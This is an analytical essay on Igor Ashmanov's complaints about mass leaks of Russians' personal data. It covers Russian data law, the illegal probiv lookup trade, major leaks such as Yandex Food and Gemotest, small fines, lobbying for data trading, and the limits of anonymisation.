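# Igor Ashmanov on personal data leaks, the data trade and "data as the new oil"

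## Who Igor Ashmanov is and how Russians' personal data leak

Igor Ashmanov, born in Moscow in 1962, is a Russian software entrepreneur and a member of the Presidential Council for Civil Society and Human Rights (the Human Rights Council). He studied mathematics at Moscow State University and started out in language software. He led the development of the MultiLex electronic dictionaries and of ORFO, a spell checker that Microsoft licensed for the Russian edition of Office in the mid-1990s. After working as chief operating officer of the search portal Rambler, he founded Ashmanov & Partners in 2001, a consultancy that helped create the Russian market for search engine optimisation (getting a client's website higher up the search results). He is also president of Kribrum, a social-media monitoring firm. Nakanune.RU's *Игорь Ашманов* (2026), an interview with him, summarises his view that personal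 data leak en masse and nobody answers for it.

The council only advises. It cannot pass laws or inspect or fine companies, and the president chooses its members. In late November 2026 Vladimir Putin dropped four members, including the film director Alexander Sokurov, as Kommersant's *Путин встретится с Советом по правам человека 11 декабря* (2026) reported on 30 November. Ashmanov was still a member that day. Members meet Putin about once a year, around Human Rights Day on 10 December, and subjects raised there can lead to orders to the government, as happened with personal data. After the meeting of 7 December 2022 Putin asked for a bill by July 2023 that would set fines for leaks as a share of company revenue, according to HSE's *Обзор правоприменительной практики по защите прав субъектов персональных данных* (2023), a review of privacy cases by a Moscow university and a law firm. A note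 by the law firm KKMP dates the resulting law to November 2024, almost two years after the meeting. The European Union and Switzerland have put Ashmanov under sanctions for justifying the invasion of Ukraine, spreading propaganda about the war and calling for tighter war censorship, according to the entry *Igor Stanislavovich Ashmanov* in the OpenSanctions database.

### What the law asks of an operator

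Russia's basic rules on personal data are in the 2006 Law on Personal Data (*О персональных данных*, Federal Law 152-FZ). It defines personal data as any information relating to a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. Its duties fall on the "operator", meaning any public body, company or individual that processes such data and decides why to process it, which data to use and what to do with it. A city education department and a food delivery company are both operators.

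In the 2023 version of the law, an operator has to:

- have a lawful ground for processing. Consent is one. Others include a contract with the person, a duty under another statute, and the operator's own legitimate interests, so long as the person's rights do not suffer;
- settle the purpose in advance, collect no more than that purpose needs, and keep databases apart if their purposes are incompatible;
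- destroy or anonymise the data once the purpose is met, unless a federal law says otherwise;
- keep the data from third parties, unless the person agrees or a federal law allows disclosure;
- be able to prove consent, which must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous, and which the person can withdraw;
- protect the data, under security rules in Article 19.

An operator may have a contractor process personal data, normally with the consent of the person the data describes. The operator is still liable to that person for what the contractor does, even if the contractor loses the data.

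The duty to destroy old data probably matters more for limiting leaks than its place in the list suggests, because deleted records can't be stolen, and several of the Russian leaks contained months or years of history.

### How data get out

Data leave an operator in one of three ways: someone breaks in or finds an unsecured database, an employee sells access, or the operator itself shares the data under a consent form. If this sharing is lawful, it is not legally a leak, though the person whose data were shared may not see much difference.

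**Hacks and open databases.** According to *What motivates leakers*, an explainer from ITMO, a university in St Petersburg, attackers exploit weak passwords and flaws in security code or plant malware, and a single infected device can eventually bring down a whole system. An open database takes even less effort to copy, because its operator has left it reachable from the internet without a password. In both cases, the intruder usually copies an entire table of customers, then sells it on hacker forums or gives it away to build a reputation. The security company F6 counted 326 leaks of Russian databases between January 2025 and June 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *Россия стала мировым лидером по утечкам. персональных данных граждан* (2026).

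**Probiv**, slang for looking somebody up, is an illegal trade with its own price lists. A customer pays for a single lookup and supplies a phone number, passport number or car number plate. A middleman then either finds an insider at a bank, phone company or police department who can pull the matching record, or searches databases that have already leaked. An insider's lookup is harder to spot than a hack because employees with access make similar queries all day.

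The state is one of the largest sources of the data on sale. Under the "Yarovaya laws" of 2016, phone companies must store customer data for the security services. *Food Delivery Leak Unmasks Russian Security Agents* (Bellingcat, 2022) describes how insiders have sold those records to outsiders. Bellingcat, an investigative group, has itself used security officers' phone records against them. Mediazona (2025), a Russian news outlet that covers courts and police, reported on a criminal case that implicated the interior ministry's own data centre. The data centre also had a government contract with a commercial search system that, much like the probiv sellers, could find a citizen by passport, vehicle, social media account or Bitcoin address.

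Insiders who leak data can be senior. In September 2026 a court near Moscow sentenced Anton Nesterov, a senior officer in the interior ministry's technical surveillance bureau, to 13 years in a penal colony. Kanev (2026), in *Caught stealing*, reports that Nesterov copied a classified database of the security service, the FSB, to a flash drive and advertised it online, and that a hacker offered 9 million roubles (about $109,000). The files held compromising material on senior officials and state bankers, not ordinary people's records. Still, the case suggests that phone companies will struggle to protect their data from insiders if even the FSB could not.

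Police have been cracking down on the trade since February 2025, when they raided Eye of God, a Telegram bot that answered probiv queries for the public. A rival, Himera, moved its staff out of Russia. By July, Meduza's *‘Too much is slipping through’* (2025) found that prices were soaring, which suggests that access had become scarcer but had not ended. The Guardian (2025) reported on 26 December that the attempt to rein in the market had backfired. In June 2026 the interior ministry and the FSB announced that they had shut five platforms, one of which sold data on 112 million Russians, as reported in Lenta.ru's *Раскрыта площадка по пробиву с продажей данных 112 миллионов россиян* (2026). That would be about three quarters of the population. The ministry has since used a new article in the criminal code to help close what Antipov (2026), in *МВД закрыло крупнейшие базы «пробива». В России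 накрыли настоящую фабрику персональных данных*, calls the largest probiv databases. According to Mediazona, the journalist Andrei Zakharov expects the top of the market to survive, because suppliers with good connections in the security services will say that they use only "publicly available" data and carry on.

The two illegal routes reinforce each other. Probiv services use stolen customer tables, and each new table makes the older ones more useful, because a phone number in one can be linked to an address in another. Telephone fraudsters use the same data. Carnegie India (2026) cites an estimate by the state-owned bank Sberbank that they took at least 295 billion roubles in 2024. It explains that leaked data make many of them particularly effective, because a caller who already knows the victim's details can pass for a bank employee or a security officer.

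**Sharing under a consent form** is the least visible of the three routes. A customer ticks a box or enters a code from a text message, and the operator may then pass the data to partners. Courts have accepted quite thin consent. HSE cites a 2017 ruling from Novosibirsk in which a loan applicant had consented by confirming contact details with a code sent by text or email. Judges disagree on whether a company may make consent a condition of service. In 2021 a commercial court for the Volga region held, in a case about insurance contracts, that taking away the right to refuse breaches the consumer's rights, but other courts have ruled the opposite. Even after a customer withdraws consent, the operator may continue if it has another lawful ground.

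Some of this sharing happens without consent. Roskomnadzor, the regulator for communications and personal data, received 42,464 complaints and enquiries about personal data in 2021. According to HSE, the most common complaints include banks and other lenders passing on data without consent and debt collectors using data they had no right to. Because these are complaints rather than confirmed violations, they show what annoys people more than how often lenders break the law.

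### A delivery service, a bank and a school platform

Yandex Food is the restaurant delivery arm of Yandex, the Russian internet company. Its order database leaked on 1 March 2022, according to ArnoldIT's *Open Source* (2022), which summarises a report in The Verge. Yandex blamed one of its employees. Bellingcat checked the data against social media profiles and other leaked databases and confirmed it was genuine. A typical record held a phone number, a first name, a delivery address with coordinates, the price of the order and the customer's instructions to the courier, which often included the front door code. The leak did not include passwords.

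Estimates of how many people this affected differ. The DataBreach.com Team's *Yandex Food Breach* (2025) reports about 49.4 million orders. DestraLegal, the legal service that organised a claim against the company, put the number of users at 23 million. The court case dealt with 58,000 customers. The number of orders is compatible with either of the other figures, but 23 million and 58,000 are hard to reconcile, and DestraLegal had an interest in the larger number.

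The leak harmed customers who had ordered food. Somebody put their names, addresses, door codes and spending on a public website, which Roskomnadzor blocked, and customers began to get advertising calls from strangers. The leak did more harm to the security services. Bellingcat found 20 orders to an FSB special operations centre outside Moscow, some with directions for getting past the barriers. It also identified a man who had often spoken by phone with the officers planning the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny.

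In April 2022 a court fined Yandex Food 60,000 roubles (around $700) for a leak of customer data. In August the company paid the same amount over a leaked database of its couriers, which had 700,000 lines of names, emails, phone numbers and encrypted passwords. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Russia* (2022) reports both fines and describes a lawsuit by customers. 33 people sued at the end of March, and about 300 more applied to join. Each wanted 100,000 roubles, more than the company's fine for the customer leak.

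The bank case is the leaked client database of Alfa-Bank, one of Russia's biggest private banks, which reportedly covered about 24 million people. That figure is less well established than the Yandex Food leak, where outside investigators tested the data and a court imposed a penalty. If the figure is right, the leak would be among the most useful to fraudsters, because knowing where someone banks gives them much of what they need for a convincing script.

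Moscow Electronic School is a state-run online learning platform that the city government built in 2016 and relied on for remote teaching during the pandemic. In December 2022 a pro-Ukrainian hacker group, NLB Team, reportedly published the data of more than 17 million children and parents: names, dates of birth, social security numbers, login details, email addresses and over 3.3 million different phone numbers, all dating from September 2021. According to Human Rights Watch's *Millions of Moscow’s Children Surveilled Long Before Data Leak*, the city denied that the data belonged to real users. A number of users told Meduza that it did. Moscow has only about 13 million inhabitants, so the 17 million may well count accounts or rows, or include former users and people from elsewhere.

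Human Rights Watch had already criticised the platform in May of that year. It found that the software tracked children across the internet outside school hours and sent their data to three advertising technology companies and the mayor's office without the children's knowledge or consent. The operator itself sent out this tracking data, while the break-in exposed the account records. Human Rights Watch mentions no penalty for either. The mayor had announced that the platform would go nationwide in January 2023.

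### What a leak cost before 2025

Yandex Food faced a maximum fine of 100,000 roubles when Roskomnadzor brought the courier case, according to Interfax's *Yandex.Eda faces 100,000-ruble fine in Russia for courier data leak* (2022). The maximum was the same for a company with billions in revenue as for a small one, so the fines on Yandex Food were not unusually lenient.

The case of Gemotest, a chain of medical laboratories, shows how little the content of a leak affected the penalty. In May 2022 the company announced that hackers had got into its network. By then, two databases were on sale on the dark web. The seller advertised 31 million rows of names, dates of birth, addresses, phone numbers and passport details in the first, and 554 million laboratory orders in the second, each with the client's name and the tests ordered. Novaya Gazeta Europe reported that a court fined the company 60,000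 roubles over the leak of 300 gigabytes of client data. By the seller's count, which the seller had reason to inflate, the fine was about a fifth of a kopeck for each row in the first database. Even if the true number of rows were a hundred times smaller, the fine would be about 20 kopecks a row.

Health data is among the special categories that the Law on Personal Data protects most strictly. The law generally bans processing it, with a list of exceptions that includes medical care. The court nevertheless applied the general provision on breaches of data rules and fined Gemotest the same amount that Yandex Food had paid for a leak of takeaway orders.

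According to HSE, a large international firm that leaked the data of 1.5 million Russian clients paid even less: 30,000 roubles, or two kopecks per client. In 2021, Roskomnadzor's offices imposed 40.2 million roubles in fines for personal data violations, less than 1,000 roubles for each complaint or enquiry received. In his foreword to the review, the lawyer Oleg Moskvitin wrote that the penalties were far too low given the danger to the public and called for higher ones.

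Courts in this period did find operators liable for leaks, and within months, so the claim that nobody answers for them is not literally true. But an insider who sells a database can go to prison for years, while a company that failed to protect one could pay less than the price of a good laptop.

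## Ashmanov's argument about leaks, data sellers and the "new oil" slogan

Ashmanov complained that nobody is held accountable for leaks in an interview that Nakanune.RU had online by 20 July 2026. His broader point, given in the headline, is that the authorities are wrong to try to solve social problems by technical means.

The complaint builds on a claim about rights that Ashmanov made in September 2020, at an online round table organised by the Human Rights Council at the TASS news agency's Moscow press centre. According to an account dated 27 September and carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he wanted the law to protect people's digital identity, by which he roughly meant their freedom "to stop using digital technology as such". He complained that people without smartphones lose their rights. His example was an experiment in schools in Perm, a city near the Urals,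 where companies had installed cameras and tracking systems on the pretext of preventing school shootings. Ashmanov argued that schoolchildren need personal space and that the systems "violate a whole list of human rights".

In these statements, Ashmanov argues that companies collect data from people who have no practical way to refuse, that the data then leak and nobody is held responsible, and that technical measures don't help because the causes are social. His argument also needs to show that somebody profits from the data and somebody gets hurt, and most of the evidence for that comes from other people.

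### Collection without much choice

The Perm example suits Ashmanov's argument because a child has to go to school and can't decline the cameras. He asserts that safety was only a "pretext", but a school may sincerely want to stop an attack and still install far more surveillance than it needs.

His remark about smartphones exaggerates, but refusing consent is hard where courts let companies insist on it, and a single consent can cover many transfers. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) described proposed Russian rules that would let a company freely transfer a user's data to other companies once it had the user's initial consent. It warned that users might lose control of their data after several transfers.

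The council's chairman, Valery Fadeyev, shares Ashmanov's concern. At the same round table, he listed surveillance, cyber fraud and the manipulation of opinion among the dangers of digitalisation, and proposed a special commission on them. He was still raising the issue six years later. Life.ru's *«КГБ и представить не мог»* (2026), published on 5 November, reports an interview in which he said that a human being is far more complex than any machine and so cannot become an appendage to one. According to the headline, he also described data collection that costs kopecks and that the KGB could not have imagined.

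### Do data leak "en masse"?

This is the best supported part of the case. In November 2024 Stanislav Kuznetsov, deputy chairman of Sberbank, told a security conference that around 90% of Russian adults already had some personal data in the public domain, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Personal data of 90% of adult Russians publicly available due to leaks* (2024). Sberbank's analysis named online shops and medical institutions as the main sources and put the share of credit institutions at 2% at most, though Sberbank, as a bank, has an interest in that figure being low. "Some personal data" could mean only a phone number and a first name, but a fraudster may not need much more than that.

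The number of leaked databases rose from 311 in 2022 to 420 in 2023 and 592 in 2024, according to *Russia’s Cyberfraud Epidemic Is Now a Political Issue* (Kolomychenko, 2026).

More recent counts are harder to interpret. CNews's *Российские компании научились защищаться* (2026) reports 54 new databases in open access in the first half of 2026, containing 24.3 million rows. It puts the 2025 figures at four times as many databases and 22 times as many rows. Chernikov's *В «Ростелекоме» заявили об утечке 370 млн записей о россиянах* reports that the telecoms company Rostelecom counted more than 370 million leaked records about Russians since the start of 2026, about two thirds of them repackaged old data. That still leaves over 120 million new records, roughly five times the CNews figure, although the Rostelecom count may cover more months.

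So leaks may well have fallen in 2026, and Ashmanov's summary fits the years before better. It's also possible that thieves now sell privately the data they used to post for free, which a count of public databases would miss.

The claim that "nobody answers" is weaker, though "few answer" would be fair. Tserkovny reports in *Роскомнадзор не выявил повторных утечек персональных данных с начала 2025 года* that, between the start of 2025 and the date of its statement, Roskomnadzor carried out 52 administrative investigations and five unscheduled inspections over reported leaks. It also drew up 40 reports of an offence, the documents that open a case for a penalty. F6 counted 326 leaked databases from January 2025 to June 2026, which works out to about one report for every eight databases. The comparison is rough, because the periods may differ and one operator can lose several databases.

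### Social causes and technical fixes

Ashmanov's headline is about the authorities and covers more than leaks, since the interview also discusses social networks and fraud. There is still a good case for it when it is applied to leaks. A police officer who sells lookups has a password and permission to use it, so encryption doesn't stop the officer from reading the records. Pay, supervision and the chance of prison would change the officer's behaviour. Similarly, no security product makes a company delete records that it would rather keep.

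The CNews headline, which says that Russian companies have learned to defend themselves, suggests otherwise. If better security explains the fall in leaked databases, technical measures do work, at least against outside hackers. But higher fines came into force in May 2025, and a company that buys better security because it fears a fine is responding to a social measure with a technical one. The 2026 counts can't separate the two effects, and Ashmanov's distinction between social and technical measures may be too sharp to be much use here.

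### Who makes money from the data

Meduza's *The information nation* describes a market in which the same records circulate repeatedly. Its subject is the GRCC, a computing centre under the Presidential Affairs Department, part of the Kremlin's administration, that sold a service called Sherlock. A client entered somebody's social media page or email address, and Sherlock returned a dossier with the person's full name, home address, passport and tax numbers, vehicle, criminal record and property abroad. In 2017 sales agents offered Sherlock and a companion product to a large insurance company for 18 million roubles a month (almost $275,500).

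Much of this is not available from open sources. Igor Bederov, a former detective who runs an investigations firm, told Meduza that Sherlock was connected to Sprut, a search interface for "grey" databases, which are leaked or stolen and traded illegally. A spokesperson for the Presidential Affairs Department denied that the centre works with illegally obtained data. Nine sources told Meduza that the system exists, and three of them said they had used it.

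The buyers included the police, whose officers had leaked many of the records. According to Meduza's sources, a search in Sherlock was quicker than a formal request. Twenty subdivisions of the interior ministry had it by November 2017. When the centre later offered an improved version, officials largely saw this as an attempt to sell the ministry its own leaked information. The ministry's central office signed only two contracts, worth 900,000 roubles in total.

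The trade dates back at least to perestroika, when former KGB officers began selling copies of Cronos, at first on discs in street markets. Cronos, one of the best known grey databases, began as a KGB project to store citizens' personal data. When Meduza investigated, many corporate security departments still expected applicants to know how to use such databases, and Meduza's sources said that Russian businesses relied on them for quick credit checks.

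Legal data brokers operate alongside this market. They gather data about people from several sources and sell the data or profiles built from it. Meduza's example is Double Data, which used open sources. It identified people who needed to refinance their debts and sold their details to microfinance lenders, updated records for debt collectors, and looked for signs of fraud for insurers. VKontakte, the largest Russian social network, wanted to stop Double Data from selling its users' open data.

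All this is good evidence that people, including some close to the state, profit from Russians' data, but it does not show that operators profit when they lose data. Yandex Food earned nothing when its order table appeared online. An operator gains from using the data before the leak and from whatever it saved on protecting them.

Profiles also let an organisation sort people. Former employees of the GRCC told Meduza that the authorities used its products to vet candidates for important posts and to screen the audience for Putin's annual call-in show. The centre's system labelled some people "terrorist", "anarchist" or "libertarian", and a social media connection to any of them was enough to bar someone from the audience. This screening requires a list of labelled people and a map of who knows whom, but little of what people now call artificial intelligence.

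Ashmanov's remarks on profiling are more mixed than his position on leaks might suggest. In 2020 he objected to the tracking of schoolchildren. But when Meduza asked him about Sherlock, he doubted that a state enterprise like the GRCC could build anything so complex, which he compared to "a second Yandex". The second part of the Nakanune.RU interview, online by 22 July 2026, is partly about AI, deepfakes and digitalisation. Its headline, *Мы не догоним США в сфере ИИ, нужны асимметричные действия* ("We will not catch up with the US in AI, asymmetric measures are needed"), is about competition.

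### Who gets hurt

Fraud victims are the clearest case. Sberbank estimates that they lose hundreds of billions of roubles a year. Leaked data did not cause all of those losses, and nobody seems to have measured how much it did cause. The harm to security officers is also well documented, because investigators used the Yandex Food table to find them.

The evidence is weaker for soldiers. A former GRCC analyst told Meduza that the centre was racing Bellingcat to locate selfies that Russian soldiers posted from Syria and the Donbas. The soldiers had posted these pictures themselves, so better database protection would not have helped them.

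Some Russian commentators go further and treat leaks as a matter of national security. Balabanova (2026), in *Утечки данных*, reports lawyer Elena Shalaton's view that saboteurs and foreign intelligence services use data from delivery services, banks, transport hubs and clinics to blackmail and recruit people. This is plausible, since a recruiter could use a record of debts or an embarrassing illness to pressure someone, but it is hard to check because recruiters keep their methods secret.

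Officials and ordinary customers want slightly different protection. At the council's meeting with Putin on 7 December 2022, Kirill Kabanov, the head of the National Anti-Corruption Committee, raised the Yandex Food and Gemotest leaks and proposed making it a crime to use leaked personal data. Putin liked the idea. Meduza's *Putin welcomes idea of criminalizing leaked personal data use* (2022) pointed out that investigative journalists often use such databases too. A ban on use would protect officials from reporters as much as pensioners from fraudsters, and it would impose no obligation on the company that lost the data.

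### "Data is the new oil"

Clive Humby, a British mathematician who worked on the supermarket chain Tesco's loyalty card, usually gets the credit for the "new oil" slogan, which dates from 2006. He meant that data, like crude oil, are valuable but of little use until refined.

At the 2017 St Petersburg economic forum, speakers called big data the "new oil" of the digital economy and wanted the government to oversee it to prevent uncontrolled sales, according to The Speaker News Journal's *Russian Gov Wants Control of Big Data*. Big data is still promoted as a source of wealth. *Цифровой ускоритель* (2026), a press release on the website of the newspaper Vedomosti, claims that it could contribute as much as 14.5 trillion roubles to Russian GDP.

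Ashmanov's quoted remarks from 2020 do not mention oil, but they fit badly with the slogan. If data are a natural resource, the only questions left are who extracts them and on what terms. A right to stop using digital technology would let people prevent some data about themselves from being extracted at all.

The comparison with oil also suggests that data has an owner. In Russia the subsoil belongs to the state, and Natalya Kasperskaya, the software entrepreneur who is married to Ashmanov, has drawn the same conclusion about data. "I believe that data should be owned by the state," she told TASS in 2016 (The Moscow Times, 2016). She argued that what users write no longer belongs to them once it is on the internet, and she worried about foreign companies getting hold of it. State ownership is close to the opposite of a personal right to withdraw, and it would be unfair to attribute her view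 to Ashmanov.

As economics, the analogy fails in several places, and most of the failures help Ashmanov's case.

Unlike oil, which is used up when burned, a customer table can be stolen by copying it, and each buyer can sell it again. The operator may not notice the theft, since the original is still there. The repackaged records in Rostelecom's count show how long a table can stay in circulation.

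A leak is also close to irreversible. According to Life.ru's *Лантратова предупредила о последствиях утечки персональных данных* (2026), the human rights ombudsman, Yana Lantratova, said in an interview on 7 September 2026 that a person can replace a password or a bank card but often cannot "take back" biometrics, a medical history, a home address or passport details. Oil spills also do lasting damage, but crews can clean up at least some of the oil. A penalty after a leak punishes the operator but does not restore anyone's privacy.

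Refining data also differs from refining oil. Kaspersky's *Data is not the oil and other observations of data protection legislation* points out that refined crude gives you jet fuel, while "refined data gives you an individual". Most pieces of data that people generate are not very personal on their own, but they become personal when somebody combines them. In one example from Meduza's investigation, Evgeny Venediktov, who developed software for monitoring social media, had a leaked table of orders from the online shop Wildberries. He could use it to look up a phone number and find the name and address on an order. Venediktov said that this was for demonstration and that he did not sell it.

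The last difference is who bears the loss. An oil company that loses a tanker loses its own oil, but a clinic that leaks patient records still has them, and the patients bear most of the damage. A company deciding how much to spend on security will weigh its own likely losses, such as fines, lawsuits and departing customers. It has little financial reason to count what a fraudster might later take from the people whose data leaked. Economists call this an externality, and it can arise without bad intent. Oil has externalities too, since a spill ruins beaches that the oil company never owned, and for leaks this is probably the most useful part of the comparison.

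### The charge of self-interest

An obvious objection to Ashmanov is that his family makes money both from collecting data and from protecting it. His firm Kribrum collects and analyses social media posts. Kasperskaya heads InfoWatch, which, according to IntelliNews' *Natalya Kasperskaya* (2026), dominates the Russian market for leak-prevention software. This software monitors what employees send, print or copy to a flash drive, and alerts the company or blocks the transfer if it detects, for example, a customer list. The more companies fear leaks, the more of this software they are likely to buy. IntelliNews also describes Kasperskaya as a major lobbyist for the Russian IT sector. Ashmanov does not appear to have answered the objection in public.

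The two businesses have different interests. Stricter limits on gathering people's data could hurt Kribrum, so Ashmanov's argument for a right to stay out of digital systems goes, if anything, against his own company's interests. Alarm about leaks suits InfoWatch, but his claim that technical means can't solve social problems doesn't, because InfoWatch sells a technical means.

The objection does not affect most of the argument, because Sberbank's 90% figure, the counts of leaked databases and the tiny fines before 2025 do not depend on what Ashmanov sells. It matters more for claims that rest on his word, such as his account of the motive behind the Perm cameras. It would also matter if he recommended a remedy that required companies to buy leak-prevention software.

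A more serious problem with Ashmanov's argument is consistency. Meduza calls him one of the few Russian IT entrepreneurs to have defended the Yarovaya laws, and adds an allegation that he benefited from them personally. Insiders have sold phone records stored under those laws. If large stores of personal data routinely leak, that is an argument against the stores the state orders companies to keep as well as those companies build for profit.

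## The case for using and trading data

The Big Data Association lobbies for companies to use and trade data more freely. Its roughly fifteen members include Sber (the group around Sberbank), Yandex, VK, the classifieds site Avito, the recruitment site HeadHunter and the telecoms companies Rostelecom and Beeline, according to CNews' *Сбербанк, «Авито», VK и «Яндекс» возжелали без разрешения скармливать персональные данные россиян* (2026). These companies hold some of the largest collections of personal data in Russia.

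Part of the government agrees with them. Maxim Kolesnikov, first deputy minister of economic development, called data "a new asset" at a forum in October 2026, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Колесников: Компании смогут получать лицензии на обезличивание данных* (2026). He said that many companies already anonymise and resell data within their own groups, but in a legal grey zone because the legislation is patchy. His ministry proposes exchanges where companies could trade data legally, and licences for firms that anonymise it. Ferenets (2025) reports in a banking magazine that the digital minister promised in 2025 to look favourably on a data exchange. The two ministries were still discussing it in October 2026.

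Anastasia Morosanova (2025), an economist at Moscow State University, sets out the economic argument in *Большие, персональные, обезличенные данные*. Digital data cost almost nothing to collect and pass on, and many companies can use the same database at once without reducing its value. This is also why a thief can sell the same stolen data many times. It follows that a database is partly wasted if only its owner may use it.

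Morosanova also argues that vague law holds the market back. Companies can't tell where personal data end, so to be safe they treat nearly everything as personal. She would separate personal data from other data. A passport number or an email address lets a company identify or contact someone but adds nothing to an analysis of what people buy, so the company could remove it and lose very little. She cites research suggesting that the European Union's strict privacy regulation reduced innovation and investment in digital industries, and that small firms were affected most. But she also warns that the association represents only commercial firms, which could be risky for consumers.

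### What companies and officials want the data for

In credit scoring, a lender predicts whether an applicant will repay by comparing them with past borrowers. More data can help people who have never had a loan, because the lender can instead check, for example, whether they pay their phone bill. Banks detect fraud in a similar way, by learning what a customer's normal payments look like and holding up transfers that don't fit. Fraud detection is probably the best answer to Ashmanov, since a bank that knows less about its customers will be worse at noticing when somebody is emptying their accounts.

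Both uses, however, eventually require identifying a person. A bank can build its model from anonymised records, but it has to know whose transfer it is blocking. An advertiser that wants to send a particular customer an offer also has to know who that customer is.

City planning needs much less personal detail, because a planner has to know how many children live in a district but not who they are. When the digital ministry drafted its rules on anonymised data, it gave science and decisions about where to build roads and schools as examples of how such data could be used, according to Interfax.

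According to Ferenets, Anna Serebryanikova, the association's president, said in November 2025 that companies now want data above all for AI, whereas in 2018 the association had concentrated on making data available. Antipov (2026), in *«Яндекс», Сбер и VK хотят учить ИИ на ваших данных*, explains that developers have mostly trained AI models on data from their own companies, subsidiaries and partners, but now also need large anonymised datasets on user behaviour, medical statistics and particular industries. Synthetic data, artificial records with the same statistical patterns as real ones, meet part of this need.

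### The 14.5 trillion roubles

*Цифровой ускоритель*, a press release that the Vedomosti website carried on 26 June 2026, forecasts 14.5 trillion roubles of GDP, the biggest number in the debate. That would be around 7% of Russian GDP, which is a little over 200 trillion roubles. The forecast deserves less weight than an estimate from a study with a published method, because the headline gives it as a maximum and press releases are promotional.

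The forecast must include gains in other industries as well as sales of data and software, because it is 27 times the size of the whole Russian market for big data and AI in 2025. That market came to 528 billion roubles, according to a study by the association, the consultancy B1 and the technology portal TAdviser, which Kommersant's *Российский рынок больших данных вырос за 2025 год на 20%* (2026) reports. It is hard to separate what data contributed to gains in other industries from what new equipment or better management did. HSE's *Экономический эффект от внедрения технологий искусственного интеллекта в России* (2025) gives a comparable forecast for AI of 11.6 trillion roubles of GDP in 2030. The two forecasts shouldn't be added together, since AI models run on big data and the figures probably overlap a lot.

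The market grew by 20% in 2025, twice as fast as the Russian IT market as a whole. Serebryanikova expects it to reach at least 1.2 trillion roubles by 2030, which would require growth of about 18% a year from the 2025 level. That is possible, but Kommersant reports that experts expect a slowdown because companies have finished the projects that paid off fast. The association's own director also sees signs of a slowdown across the wider technology market.

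There is better evidence for gains that companies have already made. *Thanks to AI, Russian industrial enterprises earned an additional 0.5 trillion rubles* (www1.ru, 2025) reports that the association studied 47 cases and concluded that industrial companies earned more than 0.5 trillion roubles extra from their data in 2023 and 2024. Oil and gas companies accounted for 241 billion of this. A lobby group may well pick successful cases, but the sum is large even after a generous discount. It isn't relevant to the argument about privacy, however, because the data describe machines and production processes, which companies can analyse without learning anything about their customers.

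Banks' gains are more relevant, since much of the data a bank holds is about people. An executive at T-Bank put the effect of AI on the bank's operations at tens of billions of roubles a year, but that figure includes savings unrelated to customer data.

The industry has been too optimistic before. Ferenets writes that the 2018 hypothesis that big data would by itself generate substantial economic growth was not confirmed, partly because AI developed separately and the industry lost time. The new forecasts may still be right, but this is a reason to trust measured gains more than projected ones.

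### "Data Economy" and the state's data platform

"Data Economy" is a national project, one of the large programmes through which the Russian government funds its priorities, and it replaced the "Digital Economy" project in 2025. Data trading is only one part of it. *Нацпроект Экономика данных*, a 2024 slide deck by Gleb Shuklin of the Big Data Association, also lists AI, platforms for government services, cloud computing, quantum technology, cybersecurity and staff training in the planned project. According to ANO Digital Economy, an industry body, the project's aims for the data market include bringing data into commercial circulation, protecting them better and opening up more government data. Shuklin expects the project to bring both new opportunities and new threats.

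When the head of T-Bank asked for AI to get concessions like those the IT sector gets, deputy prime minister Dmitry Grigorenko replied that companies should first learn to measure in money what the technology achieves.

A separate law, 233-FZ of August 2024, sets the rules on anonymised data, which took effect on 1 September 2025 (Elizaveta Sorokina, *Новые требования к обезличиванию персональных данных*, 2025). Any operator, from a bank to a small clinic, must hand over anonymised data if the digital ministry asks for them. The data go into a state system called the "Unified information platform of the national data management system". State and municipal bodies get access straight away. Businesses that meet the requirements get access to a dataset a year after it entered the system, according to the law firm Denuo.

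Denuo's *New personal data anonymisation requirements* (2025) describes how a request works. The ministry sends it through the operator's online account or by registered mail and lists the data it wants. The operator has five working days to reply online, or 30 by other means. An operator that doesn't have the data must explain this within five working days. If the ministry finds mistakes in the anonymisation, the operator must correct them and resubmit the data.

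Denuo lists the grounds for a request as the risk of natural or industrial disasters, counter-terrorism, a state of emergency and quarantine. These are narrower than the ministry's talk of roads and schools suggests, and none obviously covers deciding where to put a school.

The operator can anonymise the data in five ways:

- replace names with codes and keep the key separately;
- delete, mask or blur details, for example by changing an age of 25 to "20–30";
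- split the dataset into parts and store them apart;
- shuffle entries within the dataset;
- merge people into groups and give only totals, averages or percentages.

Only the last of these, called "transformation" in the rules, removes individual records altogether. It also has the least state support. Under a government decree of 28 October 2026, the ministry will supply free software for it only from 1 September 2029, according to ComNews' *В 2029 г. Минцифры предоставит бесплатный софт для обезличивания данных* (2026). Until then, operators need their own programs, approved by the ministry and the FSB. A ministry spokesperson told ComNews that combining data from different operators in this way is a new task and that practical experience is only now building up.

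The operator does not need new consent from the people in the database. Ashmanov does not appear to have commented publicly on these rules. The rules conflict with the right to opt out that he argued for in 2020, because a person can't withdraw from a dataset the ministry has ordered a company to supply.

### Can someone trace anonymised data back to a person?

Russian law defines anonymising as making it impossible to tell whose data they are "without additional information", a definition quoted in *Big data по-русски и обезличивание ПДн в 2025 г* by Mikhail Ratushny (2024), who runs data protection at the online marketplace Ozon. Someone with additional information might therefore still identify people, so much depends on what other information is available. Denuo points out that anonymised data legally remain personal data and need protection even after an operator has handed them to the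 state.

Removing names from data protects people less than most expect, because a combination of ordinary details can be rare. Mikhail Timaev of the IT company IT Task told ComNews that age, place of residence and occupation are sometimes enough to identify a person when compared with other sources. For example, a small town may have thousands of women in their forties but only one who is a notary.

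Movements are even more distinctive. The classic study, *Unique in the Crowd* (2013) by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues, analysed 15 months of phone locations for 1.5 million people. The locations were precise only to the nearest hour and phone mast, but four of them were enough to single out 95% of the people. In 2021, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye estimated that four points would still single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million, so a larger dataset gives people very little extra protection.

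People on both sides often confuse singling out a record with putting a name to it. In 2006 Netflix published its subscribers' film ratings without their names. Morosanova, citing a popular book on big data, writes that outsiders used the film site IMDb and social networks to identify 84% of users. This overstates the result. Knowing someone's ratings of six lesser-known films would pick out a single subscriber 84% of the time, but the researchers matched only a couple of records to actual IMDb accounts. To name everyone else, they would have needed a second database that covered the same people and included their names.

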